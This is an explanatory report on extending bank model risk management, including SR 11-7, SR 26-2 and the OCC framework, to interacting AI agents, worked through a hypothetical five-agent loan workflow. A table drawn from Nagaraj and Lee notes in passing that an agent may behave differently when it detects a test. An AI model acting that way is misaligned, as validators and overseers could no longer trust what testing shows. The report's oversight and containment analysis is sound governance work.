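# Applying bank model risk management to interacting AI agents

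## Bank model risk management and what interacting agents change

Model risk management is how banks list, test, challenge and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. It developed around statistical tools such as credit scores and calculations of trading risk, and from 2011 to 2026 American banks based it on a single supervisory text. Banks now also run AI agents, which look up records, choose their next step and carry it out, and often pass work to agents from other suppliers. How well model risk management fits groups of agents depends on what regulators could assume about a model when they wrote the supervisory text.

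### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out bank model risk management in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call the document SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates.

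A credit scorecard is about the plainest example. A loan officer enters a few facts about a small firm, say its years in business, its late payments and its debt relative to revenue. The scorecard awards points for each and adds them up. Its developers chose the points by fitting a statistical formula to past loans, so that the total stands for the odds of repayment. Suppose a bank sets the scale so that 600 points mean 30 good loans for every bad one, and each further 20 points double those odds. For a score *s*:

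odds = 30 × 2^((*s* − 600)/20), and probability of default = 1/(1 + odds)

A firm with 600 points then has an estimated default probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. At 640 points the odds are 120 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.8%. A person or a rule in another system, not the scorecard, compares the score with a cut-off and decides whether to lend.

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The scorecard can be wrong if, for example, its developers fitted the points to loans from a boom. Firms with 600 points may then default far more often than one time in 31 once a recession comes. A sound scorecard can also be misused, as when a branch scores new companies with one that developers fitted to firms with ten years of accounts.

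The best-known case occurred at JPMorgan Chase, less than a year after the guidance came out. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The portfolio's net notional size tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. In January that growth pushed the whole bank over its limit for value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, here on about one day in twenty. According to Senator Carl Levin at the hearing published as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the chief executive approved a temporary increase in the limit. Staff of the investment office then hurried through approval of a new VaR model, which halved the office's reported risk overnight. An internal email from that month,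 among the hearing's exhibits, includes the advice to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Another email shows the bank-wide figure dropping by $53 million in a day to $108 million, below the limit of $125 million.

The spreadsheet that calculated the office's VaR also contained a formula error that lowered the result, according to the bank's own report, as summarised in Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). Losses eventually passed $6 billion. Another of the bank's risk measures had projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the number as "garbage". The new VaR model helped suppress a warning that people at the bank wanted suppressed. It did not make the trades, however, and the subcommittee found much else wrong, including prices that traders had shaded to hide losses.

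### The practice since 2011

Model risk teams work mostly to prevent that kind of episode. They start with the inventory, a firm-wide register of models in use, in development or recently retired. The bank records each model's purpose, restrictions on use, inputs and their sources, outputs, the people responsible, the date of the last update, when the model was validated and how long that validation should hold. The branch manager would see in the scorecard's entry that start-ups fall outside its scope. Banks also rank models by how much damage an error could do, and spend more effort on those that could do the most.

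The next step is validation, which the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted done by people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in its approval. They applied the same principles to models from vendors. Validators judge, among other things, whether the model is conceptually sound. For the scorecard, a validator checks that the variables make sense and that the old loans resemble today's applicants, then changes the inputs slightly, one at a time and together, to see whether the score jumps when it should not.

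Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. If 2,000 firms with 600 points took loans, the scorecard predicts about 65 defaults. If the scorecard is right and the firms default independently, the count will fall between roughly 49 and 80 about 95% of the time. If 95 firms defaulted, the validators would look for a cause. The comparison has to use loans from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, a procedure that bankers call back-testing.

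Ongoing monitoring continues validation while a model is in daily use. Staff check that data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and they compare the model's results with those of an alternative model. They also count overrides, which are cases where a loan officer ignores the model's score. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently outperform the model, suggest that the model needs rebuilding. Banks review each model at least once a year, and any material change requires its own validation.

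The principle behind all of this is what the agencies called effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. A competent validator whom the trading desk can rush lacks the other two. Banks usually divide the duties among three lines of defence, a division the 2011 text describes without using that phrase. The business unit owns the model and its risk, an independent risk function controls validation and can restrict the model's use, and internal audit checks whether the other two do their work, including whether the inventory is complete.

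The agencies told banks to consider aggregate model risk, which comes from dependencies among models and from data, assumptions or methods that several models share. Developers had to examine how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. The text contains almost nothing on how to measure any of this. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that when model A feeds model B and A fails its validation, banks have no formal procedure for deciding what happens to B. Staff decide case by case, which is tolerable with a few models that change slowly.

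The April 2026 version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text, does not close that gap for agents because it leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope.

### Agents in banks

An agent is a system that plans, uses tools and takes actions over several steps. It is built on a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model usually run by an outside provider. Ordinary software gives the foundation model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a credit-bureau lookup or a payment order. The foundation model produces text that names a tool and the values to send to it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the foundation model again. This repeats until the task is done or some limit stops it.

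Agents interact in several ways, and one workflow can contain all of them. An agent can hand a task to another agent and wait for the result. It can also read what another agent wrote, perhaps days earlier, without contacting it. Agents can share a memory, such as a case file, or a tool, such as a customer database, so that one agent's changes affect what the next one finds. They can also negotiate, exchanging offers until they settle or give up, which matters most when they serve different parties.

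Financial firms have adopted agents quickly but given most of them little autonomy. The main official evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of all kinds of financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 80% of firms have deployed agents and 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms claimed to understand those third-party systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. For large banks worldwide, the evidence comes from counts of public announcements, a less precise measure. CIO Dive reported that nine of 50 large firms had documented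 agents in pilot or production in the first half of 2025. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), which tracks 50 banks, classed 31% of the new AI uses announced in the first quarter of 2026 as agentic, up from 15% a quarter earlier. In the second quarter, Evident found that six more banks had announced their first agentic use, and judged that agents were spreading to more banks but their uses were not becoming more ambitious.

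### A lending example

In this hypothetical workflow, a bank uses five agents to handle 1,000 small-business loan applications a day. The agents have more freedom than most firms in the British survey allow, to make the difficulties easier to see.

| Agent | Supplier | Foundation model | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document agent | Vendor A | X | Reads bank statements and accounts, and writes a summary into the case file |
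| Credit agent | Vendor B | X | Reads the summary, calls the bank's scorecard and recommends a decision |
| Fraud agent | Vendor C | Y | Looks for forged documents and suspicious patterns, and can put a case on hold |
| Offer agent | The bank itself | X | Sets the amount, rate and terms, and deals with the applicant |
| Payment agent | Vendor A | X | Pays out the loan and records it |

The scorecard is the ordinary one described above, with a cut-off of 600 points. It is listed in the bank's model inventory and has passed validation. Some applicants use their own agents to submit documents and negotiate the rate with the offer agent. The bank did not choose the applicants' agents and cannot inspect them.

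The supplier column lists three vendors and an in-house team, but the next column shows that four of the five agents run on foundation model X. One fault in X could therefore disrupt document reading, credit recommendations, offers and payments at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat such a shared model as a common exposure that a bank cannot reduce by adding more agents.

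### Four assumptions under strain

The older practice works best when a model stays the same between reviews. A scorecard's points change only when somebody at the bank changes them, and that triggers a new validation. An agent's behaviour depends on its foundation model, its written instructions, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use. The provider of X can update it on its own schedule, and an employee can reword the credit agent's instructions in an afternoon. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that neither event may count as a model change under the bank's procedures, so the validation status in the inventory can go out of date without anyone breaking a rule. Banks have dealt with milder versions of this problem in models that re-estimate themselves as new data arrive and in purchased scores that vendors revise. With a revised score, though, a validator can run the old and new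 versions on the same past loans and compare the results. A revised agent may reach the same recommendation using different tools, a change that comparing recommendations would miss.

A second assumption is that a model's output is an estimate. A wrong credit score does no harm until somebody lends on it, and much of the discipline's protection comes from a loan officer's chance to override the score first. The payment agent acts on its own output, so its error is a wrong payment. Trading programs and card-fraud filters also acted on their own long before foundation models, but their programmers limited them to a short list of acts, such as buy, sell or block. An agent with access to email, a customer database and a payment system can combine them in an order that nobody specified. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because an agent that can move money can be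 as accurate as one that can only read records.

Validators also expect repeatable behaviour. The scorecard returns the same score when given the same firm twice. Some older models use random numbers, as when a bank simulates thousands of possible market moves to estimate a loss, but the modeller can fix the random sequence to reproduce a result, and the sampling error shrinks predictably as the number of simulations grows. An agent's behaviour can vary at every step, and an early difference can change which tools it calls later. Suppose the credit agent mishandles an ordinary application once in 1,000 runs. A validator who tries 500 ordinary applications has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no failure. In live use, at 1,000 applications a day, the bank should expect one failure a day. A test of that size can also miss a rare defect in a scorecard, but once somebody finds the input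 that triggers the defect, they can reproduce it at will. Rerunning an application that the agent mishandled will probably produce a correct answer.

The last assumption is that the model has a known boundary, so the validator can tell where it stops, what goes in and what comes out. Chains of models have always blurred this boundary a little. At JPMorgan, the investment office's VaR fed the bank-wide figure, so that office's new model brought the whole bank back under its limit. But such a chain changes slowly, and an analyst can draw it. Agents select tools and pass on tasks while they run, so the systems involved in a decision can differ from one application to the next. In the lending example, they can even include a stranger's agent on the other side of a negotiation.

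Narayanan and Nagaraj go further, writing that standard practice has no provision for risks that arise when separately validated agents interact. This slightly understates the 2011 text, which explicitly mentioned interaction among models. Their evidence is a design argument and a simulation with 17 agents, not experience from a bank. Still, it is easy to construct a hypothetical example of the problem they describe.

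Suppose a firm applying for a loan has debts of $150,000 and uploads 18 months of bank statements showing total deposits of $450,000, or $300,000 a year. The document agent correctly reports total deposits as "revenue", as Vendor A designed it to. Vendor B designed the credit agent to treat "revenue" as a yearly figure, which is what the scorecard needs. The firm's debt therefore appears to be 33% of its yearly revenue instead of 50%. If that difference raises its score by 20 points, from 590 to 610, its estimated default probability drops from 4.5% to 2.3% and it passes the cut-off. The fraud agent correctly finds that the documents are genuine, the offer agent prices the loan for a safer borrower, and the payment agent pays it out.

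Every agent in the chain met its own specification, and so did the scorecard. The fault came from composition, the joining of separately built agents into one workflow. An agreed definition of "revenue" would have prevented it, as it would between two ordinary models. But ordinary models exchange a fixed set of fields, which a validator can check once. Agents pass much of their information to one another as free text, so one check may not be enough, because the document agent may word tomorrow's summary differently.

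## Deciding which rules and which framework apply

The misreading of the "revenue" figure arose between the document agent and the credit agent, while the scorecard worked as its validators had approved. To decide who should have caught the error, a model risk team first has to know which supervisory texts cover each part of the workflow. Since April 2026, US guidance on models has covered the scorecard but none of the five agents.

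### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2 after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The new guidance keeps most of the 2011 definition of a model, but a quantitative method must now be "complex" to count, and the list of theories it can apply no longer includes mathematical ones. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on any of the listed theories. JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet would still count, because its arithmetic produced a statistical estimate of loss.

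The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although a smaller bank may need it if it relies on many complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a move towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

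In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The document still covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. For tools it does not cover, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. Agents therefore still need controls, but each bank has to work out which ones. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the lack of guidance does not remove a bank's obligation to face the risks.

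In its bulletin on the new text, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies would publish a request for information, a formal call for comments, "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy paper, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. Publishing the request will not in itself bring agents into the guidance.

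### The lending example under the guidance

The scorecard stays in scope because its points come from a statistical formula, even though adding them up is simple arithmetic. A bank would have a weak case for excluding it as too simple to be "complex", since it affects 1,000 applications a day. The cut-off of 600 points, taken alone, is a fixed rule and probably falls outside the scope. The agents fall outside because they are agentic, regardless of what they do.

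SR 26-2 therefore covers only part of a single credit decision. Validators can apply it to the scorecard's points, data and past performance, but it includes no instruction to check how the credit agent chooses the number it enters as yearly revenue.

SR 26-2 covers the use of a model as well as its construction, and the agencies warn that even a sound model can carry high risk if it is misapplied. Entering an 18-month total as a yearly figure is one such misuse. The scorecard's owner can therefore demand evidence about the credit agent's inputs without claiming that the agent is a model. This argument applies only to agents that feed or use a model, so it gives no reason to examine the payment agent, which pays out money without using one.

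Outcomes analysis of the scorecard would be a poor substitute for checking the agents. Suppose 2,000 firms borrow with recorded scores of 610, but 300 of them would have scored 590 without the revenue error. The scorecard predicts 46 defaults, and the true expected number is about 53. If the recorded scores were correct and firms defaulted independently, the number of defaults would fall between 33 and 59 about 95% of the time. With the error, the number would exceed 59 only about one time in six, and the bank would have to wait for the loans to go bad before it could count them.

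Even if monitoring raised an alarm, it would be recorded against the scorecard rather than the agents that made the mistake. The scorecard's owner might then refit a sound model to compensate, while the owners of the document agent and the credit agent could each show that their agent met its specification. SR 26-2 recommends clear responsibilities over a model's life, but the bank has to name, on its own initiative, a person responsible for the decision that the whole workflow produces.

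The same split appears when a bank uses agents to validate models. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that the guidance covers the model being validated but not the agents that help check it. A bank could then meet every recommendation for the scorecard with evidence from a tool that the guidance does not cover.

### What examiners do in the meantime

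By June 2026, bank examiners were raising AI in routine examinations anyway, as PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026) that, according to six people familiar with the matter, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. These reports are better evidence that regulators are paying attention to AI than of what would satisfy an examiner.

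State supervisors have published more. In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Examiners are not required to use the material. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them far smaller than the $30 billion size that SR 26-2 is aimed at, so the material can reach lenders that the federal guidance mostly does not cover.

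The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the most detailed federal document, a framework for examiners, on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, adopted after an executive order, and it includes ordinary systems. In the framework, the OCC (2026) notes that the model guidance still applies to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is mainly for generative or agentic systems. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human oversight, vendors, testing and internal audit.

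The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with technical sophistication mattering less. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By that standard, the payment agent deserves more attention than the document agent. But the document agent's summary led to the bad loan, so a rating based only on what an agent can do directly would miss part of the danger. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists interdependencies among the factors a bank could weigh, along with reversibility, autonomy and the scope of an agent's permissions.

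Morrison Foerster also reports that the framework covers outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as the applicants' agents in the lending example. It is cautious about model risk management. Some principles "may be instructive", and a bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates an agent to suit how quickly the agent changes and how unpredictably it behaves.

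The model guidance, SR 26-2, still treats assessing aggregate model risk as sound practice. The November framework may help identify how AI risk passes from one risk category to another, but the OCC adds that it does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". Banks therefore have a clear recommendation to assess the combined risk of their slow-moving models, but no such recommendation for agents, whose connections can change from one application to the next.

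The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster, so an examiner who finds a badly controlled agent has to rely on the general law. A joint OCC and FDIC rule, described in Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, has made that more demanding. Examiners must now use objective facts and explain the basis for any finding of unsafe or unsound practice, and for any "matter requiring attention", the usual formal notice that a bank must fix something. That explanation should be easy to write when a payment agent has sent money to the wrong accounts, but harder when two agents each work properly and have not yet caused a loss together.

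The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, as Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have instead asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from agencies that spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

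### Other jurisdictions

A bank that runs the same workflow in several countries will find the boundary in a different place in each.

| Text | Status | Reach over agents and their interactions |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Issued April 2026; not enforceable | Excludes agents; recommends assessing interactions among models |
| US: OCC examiner framework | Issued November 2026; not enforceable | Covers agents; does not require banks to aggregate their risk |
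| UK: SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority | Published May 2023; in effect since May 2024 | Does not single out agents, but its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs; covers dependencies among models |
| Canada: Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Final text September 2025; takes effect May 2027 | Includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model |
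| Singapore: AI risk management guidelines, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore | Proposed November 2025 | Include generative AI and AI agents |
| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Published January 2026; voluntary and for all industries | Deals specifically with agents, including systems of several agents |
| EU: AI Act | In force since August 2024; credit-scoring duties originally due in August 2026, with a delay to December 2027 at the latest proposed in November 2025 | Covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, whether or not it is an agent |

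The British and Canadian supervisors define a model broadly. A British bank could plausibly treat the credit agent as a model, because a recommendation in words can count as a model's output. The American definition requires a quantitative estimate, so it would be hard to apply to the credit agent even without the footnote excluding the agent. A broad definition brings the agent into the inventory and makes it subject to validation, but it does not supply a method for testing an agent that chooses its own steps.

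The European approach starts from how a system is used rather than its type. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, which brings duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The category concerns natural persons, so a limited company's loan application would normally fall outside it, while a sole trader's could fall inside. Because the duties could apply to the same agents for some applicants but not others, a bank would find it simpler to build the whole workflow to the stricter standard.

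### Extending model risk management to agents

Where supervisors leave the choice to banks, a bank can keep agents with the model risk team, build a separate framework for them, or divide their oversight among the departments that handle operations, technology and suppliers.

One argument for using the model risk team is that it already has a register, independent validators and some authority to stop a launch. The team also knows the scorecard, so it is well placed to notice that an agent is feeding the scorecard the wrong kind of revenue. Two months before the 2011 text was replaced, Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, called that text one of the few stable reference points for governing models, but doubted whether its definition of a model could accommodate autonomous systems. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues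 in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

Nagaraj and Lee examine each bank model risk management practice to see whether it would still work for interacting AI agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views are their own and they call the paper preliminary. Their comparison includes red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These are the main entries.

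| Practice in banks | Counterpart for agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | Separate teams to build, oversee and audit agents | Yes |
| Model inventory | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Review of conceptual soundness | Review of the agent's design and containment | Yes |
| Effective challenge | Independent red-teaming | In part: attackers adapt |
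| Ongoing monitoring | Records of behaviour and of foundation-model versions | In part: conditions shift, and an agent may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | In part: past cases are few and soon out of date |
| Output is an estimate | Output is an action | No |
| Diversification | Spreading work over many agents | No, if they share a foundation model |
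| Capital | Containment | No |

A bank's way of organising risk management generally transfers to AI agents better than its way of measuring risk. The bank can use the same committees and reporting lines for agents, and can adapt the formula for expected credit loss to calculate expected harm, but it has no equivalent for agents of the decades of default records used to estimate the credit formula's inputs.

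The three entries marked "yes" need a qualification when agents interact. They belong to the part of the paper about one institution relying on one agent, and Nagaraj and Lee say that another layer is necessary once many agents share a foundation model. A register can list and correctly rank all five agents in the lending example and still not record which definition of "revenue" the document agent uses.

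### Why capital does not fit

The entry on capital is the most far-reaching, because capital is what a bank falls back on when its other defences fail. Take a loan of $100,000 to a firm with 600 points, and suppose that the bank loses 45% of the money if the firm defaults. The expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost times the amount:

0.032 × 0.45 × $100,000 = $1,440

The bank covers that sum through the interest it charges. Capital, mostly money from shareholders, absorbs the much larger losses of a bad year. Under the international Basel rules for banks that use their own credit models, the formula sets capital to cover losses up to a level that should be exceeded only about once in a thousand years.

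A simple equation expresses the idea behind such a buffer. If *X* is the bank's position, *m* an added amount of cash and ρ the measured risk, then

ρ(*X* + *m*) = ρ(*X*) − *m*

Each added dollar of capital reduces the measured risk by a dollar, whatever caused the loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this does not hold for harm caused by an agent, partly because the harm has no common unit. In one session, an agent could send money to the wrong account, expose customer records and break a disclosure rule. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible rate for converting an exposed record into dollars, and think a bank that picks one anyway is hiding a value judgement in the conversion rate.

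The protections against such harm do not add up like dollars either. These protections, called containment, limit what an agent can do or how far its failure can reach, and include permissions, spending caps, human review and shutdown. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of every 100 wrong payments. A second group of equal skill, whose mistakes are independent of the first group's, would catch 16 of the remaining 20, so it would provide a fifth of the benefit for the same expense. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee with illustrative parameters, the benefit of each added unit of containment fell by almost a factor of ten from the first unit to the last. Protections also aren't interchangeable, since a bank cannot turn spare reviewers into an ability to reverse payments.

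Their last objection is that capital can cover only losses that money can repair. Holding a reserve does not let a bank take back a stolen customer file. They want to prevent such harm, for example by never giving the agent the permission it would need to cause it. They support this with a theorem that assumes human review cannot stop the act in time.

The argument is strong for stolen data but weaker for some of their other examples. They count an irrevocable payment as irreversible harm, but for the bank, an $80,000 payment it cannot recover is an $80,000 loss, which capital is meant to absorb. Banks already hold capital against operational losses, including fraud, processing errors and legal penalties, and after a data breach they eventually pay compensation and fines. Although capital can keep a bank solvent after an agent fails, it cannot restore a customer's privacy or help the bank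 decide what the agent should have been able to access.

### Building a separate framework

People who want a separate framework start from the mismatch in definitions. Narayanan and Nagaraj stress that an agent's behaviour depends on much more than its foundation model. A team that validates "the model" could therefore test the wrong object. A new framework could make the workflow the unit of validation.

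The choice of unit matters because a workflow can fail a fairness test that each of its agents passes. Suppose a bank compares approval rates for two groups and investigates when one group's rate falls below 80% of the other's, a rule of thumb that American lenders borrow from employment law. The workflow has three stages, run by a document agent, a credit agent and a fraud agent, and at each stage applicants from one group get through 92% as often as those from the other. Each agent is well above the 80% threshold, but the ratio for the whole workflow is 0.92³, or 78%, which is below it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes a governance architecture for multi-agent AI in finance intended to address this kind of gap.

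Banks could start from existing frameworks. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US Treasury issued a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon, the first two of six planned resources. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is another starting point.

The drawback is that a separate agent team would create a second boundary. That team would own the credit agent and the model risk team would still own the scorecard, so the two teams would have to agree on who checks the figures that pass between the systems. Staff would also have an incentive to describe a new tool as whichever kind of system gets the lighter review.

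### Relying on operational, technology and third-party risk management

The remaining position treats agents as new sources of risks that banks already manage. A mistaken payment is an operational loss, an agent with excessive permissions is a security weakness, and a foundation model bought from outside is a supplier that can fail. Banks have departments for each of these risks, whose staff have experience with access rights, incident response and vendor contracts that model validators often lack. The OCC's November framework is closest to this view, because under it examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category and banks need not set a separate risk appetite for it.

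This is probably the best way to control the payment agent, which is dangerous because of what it can access. It works less well for the credit agent. A technology team can confirm that the agent has only the permissions it needs, and a supplier team can review Vendor B's contract, without either team checking whether the agent's recommendations are any good. Dividing the work by type of risk also makes it easy for every department to finish its part without anyone examining the result.

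These arguments all rest on how the frameworks are designed. None of the works compares losses at banks that chose different frameworks, so a bank has to decide based on what its own agents do. For the lending workflow, a mixed arrangement is strongest. The model risk team should test and challenge the agents that shape a credit decision, because their errors pass through the scorecard. Technology and operational risk staff should set the payment agent's permissions and limits. One executive should be accountable for the resulting loans and have the authority to make the other teams agree on a definition of "revenue".

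## Listing agents and their connections, and ranking them by risk

A bank cannot hold one executive accountable for the lending workflow until its staff know which agents take part and what passes between them. Banks keep that information for models in the model inventory. They can add a single agent to it with little more than some extra fields. Connections are harder to record because agents form some of them while they work.

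### What an entry holds

The OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve suggested that a model's inventory entry should list its purpose, owner, validation dates, any exceptions to policy, and its underlying components, "which may include other models". Each business line could keep its own inventory, but one party had to maintain a firm-wide one so that the bank could judge its overall model risk. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC reduced this to the general principle that an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks individually and together.

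Other supervisors are more specific. In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* requires the inventory entry for any model with more than negligible risk to list at least its version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and dependencies. Singapore's guidelines on AI risk became final on 7 October 2026 and cover agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Their requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a handbook for Singapore's financial industry, based on the proposed version of the guidelines, that includes a part on building an AI inventory.

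An agent's inventory entry needs more fields than a scorecard's because more things can change what an agent does. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each agent that a financial firm uses in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Their paper is a working draft, and its lead author is a former acting head of the OCC. The entry below combines their fields with those of a model inventory, and its details are invented.

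| Field | Entry for the credit agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of small-business lending |
| Purpose and limits | Recommends decisions on loans of up to $250,000; not for start-ups |
| Foundation model | X, with its exact version and the company that hosts it |
| Instructions | Version 14, with a digital fingerprint of the text |
| Tools | Credit-bureau lookup, scorecard, case file |
| Permissions | May read customer records and write a recommendation; may not change customer details or approve a loan |
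| Data | Document agent's summary, credit-bureau report, lending policy |
| Memory | The case file, which three other agents also use |
| Connections | Receives work from the document agent; passes work to the offer agent; may not start other agents |
| Agreed meanings | "Revenue" covers the latest 12 months |
| Validation | Date, result, and the exact configuration that validators tested |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the instructions, and it changes if anybody alters a word. The row on agreed meanings comes from neither source and is meant to catch mismatches like the one over "revenue".

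An entry like this can be wrong from the start. The owner may copy "read only" from a policy document when the agent's login allows it to write. Hsu and colleagues therefore want every field labeled with its source: a measurement, a check against the live configuration, a signed document, the owner's word, or none. Readers can then tell whether a permission was tested or only assumed, and the record shows where two sources disagree.

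### What counts as one entry

The 2011 guidance on models called for a separate inventory entry for each variation of a model that needed its own validation, with a cross-reference to the other variations. Applying that rule to agents means choosing whether each entry covers a component, an agent or a whole workflow.

An entry for a component such as foundation model X helps the bank identify which agents to examine when X changes, but X's effect depends on the tools and permissions the bank gives it. Hsu and colleagues instead list each deployed agent, meaning one product in one configuration with one set of credentials, because a product running in a test environment with read-only access poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts. By this standard, the document agent and the payment agent need separate entries, though both come from Vendor A and run on X.

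Agent entries leave out facts that belong to no single agent, such as who is accountable for the loans and what the terms in the agents' messages mean, but a workflow entry can record them. The most practical inventory therefore has linked entries for components, agents, and workflows. The lending example would need two component entries (for X and Y), five agent entries, one workflow entry, and the scorecard's existing entry.

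Keeping a separate entry for each agent becomes unmanageable where staff create agents by the thousand. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, a large custody bank, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, and the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. On such platforms, the software can choose an agent's tools afresh in each session, and agents are continually added and removed, so separate entries would soon be out of date. They would also miss the worst faults, because a corrupted tool in the shared catalogue would affect every agent at once without appearing in any agent's entry.

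Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own entry, stating the most that any agent on it can do. The platform's software has to enforce that limit, and each agent's entry refers to it. A single session that exceeds the limit proves the platform's entry wrong and voids the entries of all the agents that rely on it. Voiding them is inconvenient but correct, since the bank would no longer know what any of those agents could reach.

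### From a list to a graph

The dependencies field in an inventory lists only an agent's direct connections. An error by the document agent can reach the payment agent even though the two never interact directly, but finding the route means following the entries one by one. The inventory is much more useful as a graph, a set of points joined by links, because software can trace such routes quickly.

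The graph needs two kinds of link. A handover is a directed link from an agent that produces something to one that uses it. A shared component links agents that can fail together, even though they may exchange nothing. These are the links in the lending example.

| Systems | Kind of link | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent → credit agent | Handover | Summary of the accounts, in free text |
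| Document agent → fraud agent | Handover | Uploaded documents and the summary |
| Credit agent ↔ scorecard | Handover in both directions | The firm's figures one way, the score the other |
| Credit agent → offer agent | Handover | Recommendation and score |
| Fraud agent → payment agent | Handover | Hold or clearance |
| Offer agent → payment agent | Handover | Agreed amount and terms |
| Document, credit, offer and payment agents | Shared component | Foundation model X |
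| Document and payment agents | Shared component | Vendor A's agent software |
| Document, credit, fraud and offer agents | Shared component | Case file |
| Offer and payment agents | Shared component | Customer database, including the accounts to be paid |

The applicants' own agents also exchange offers with the offer agent, but the bank cannot fill in an entry for a system it does not control.

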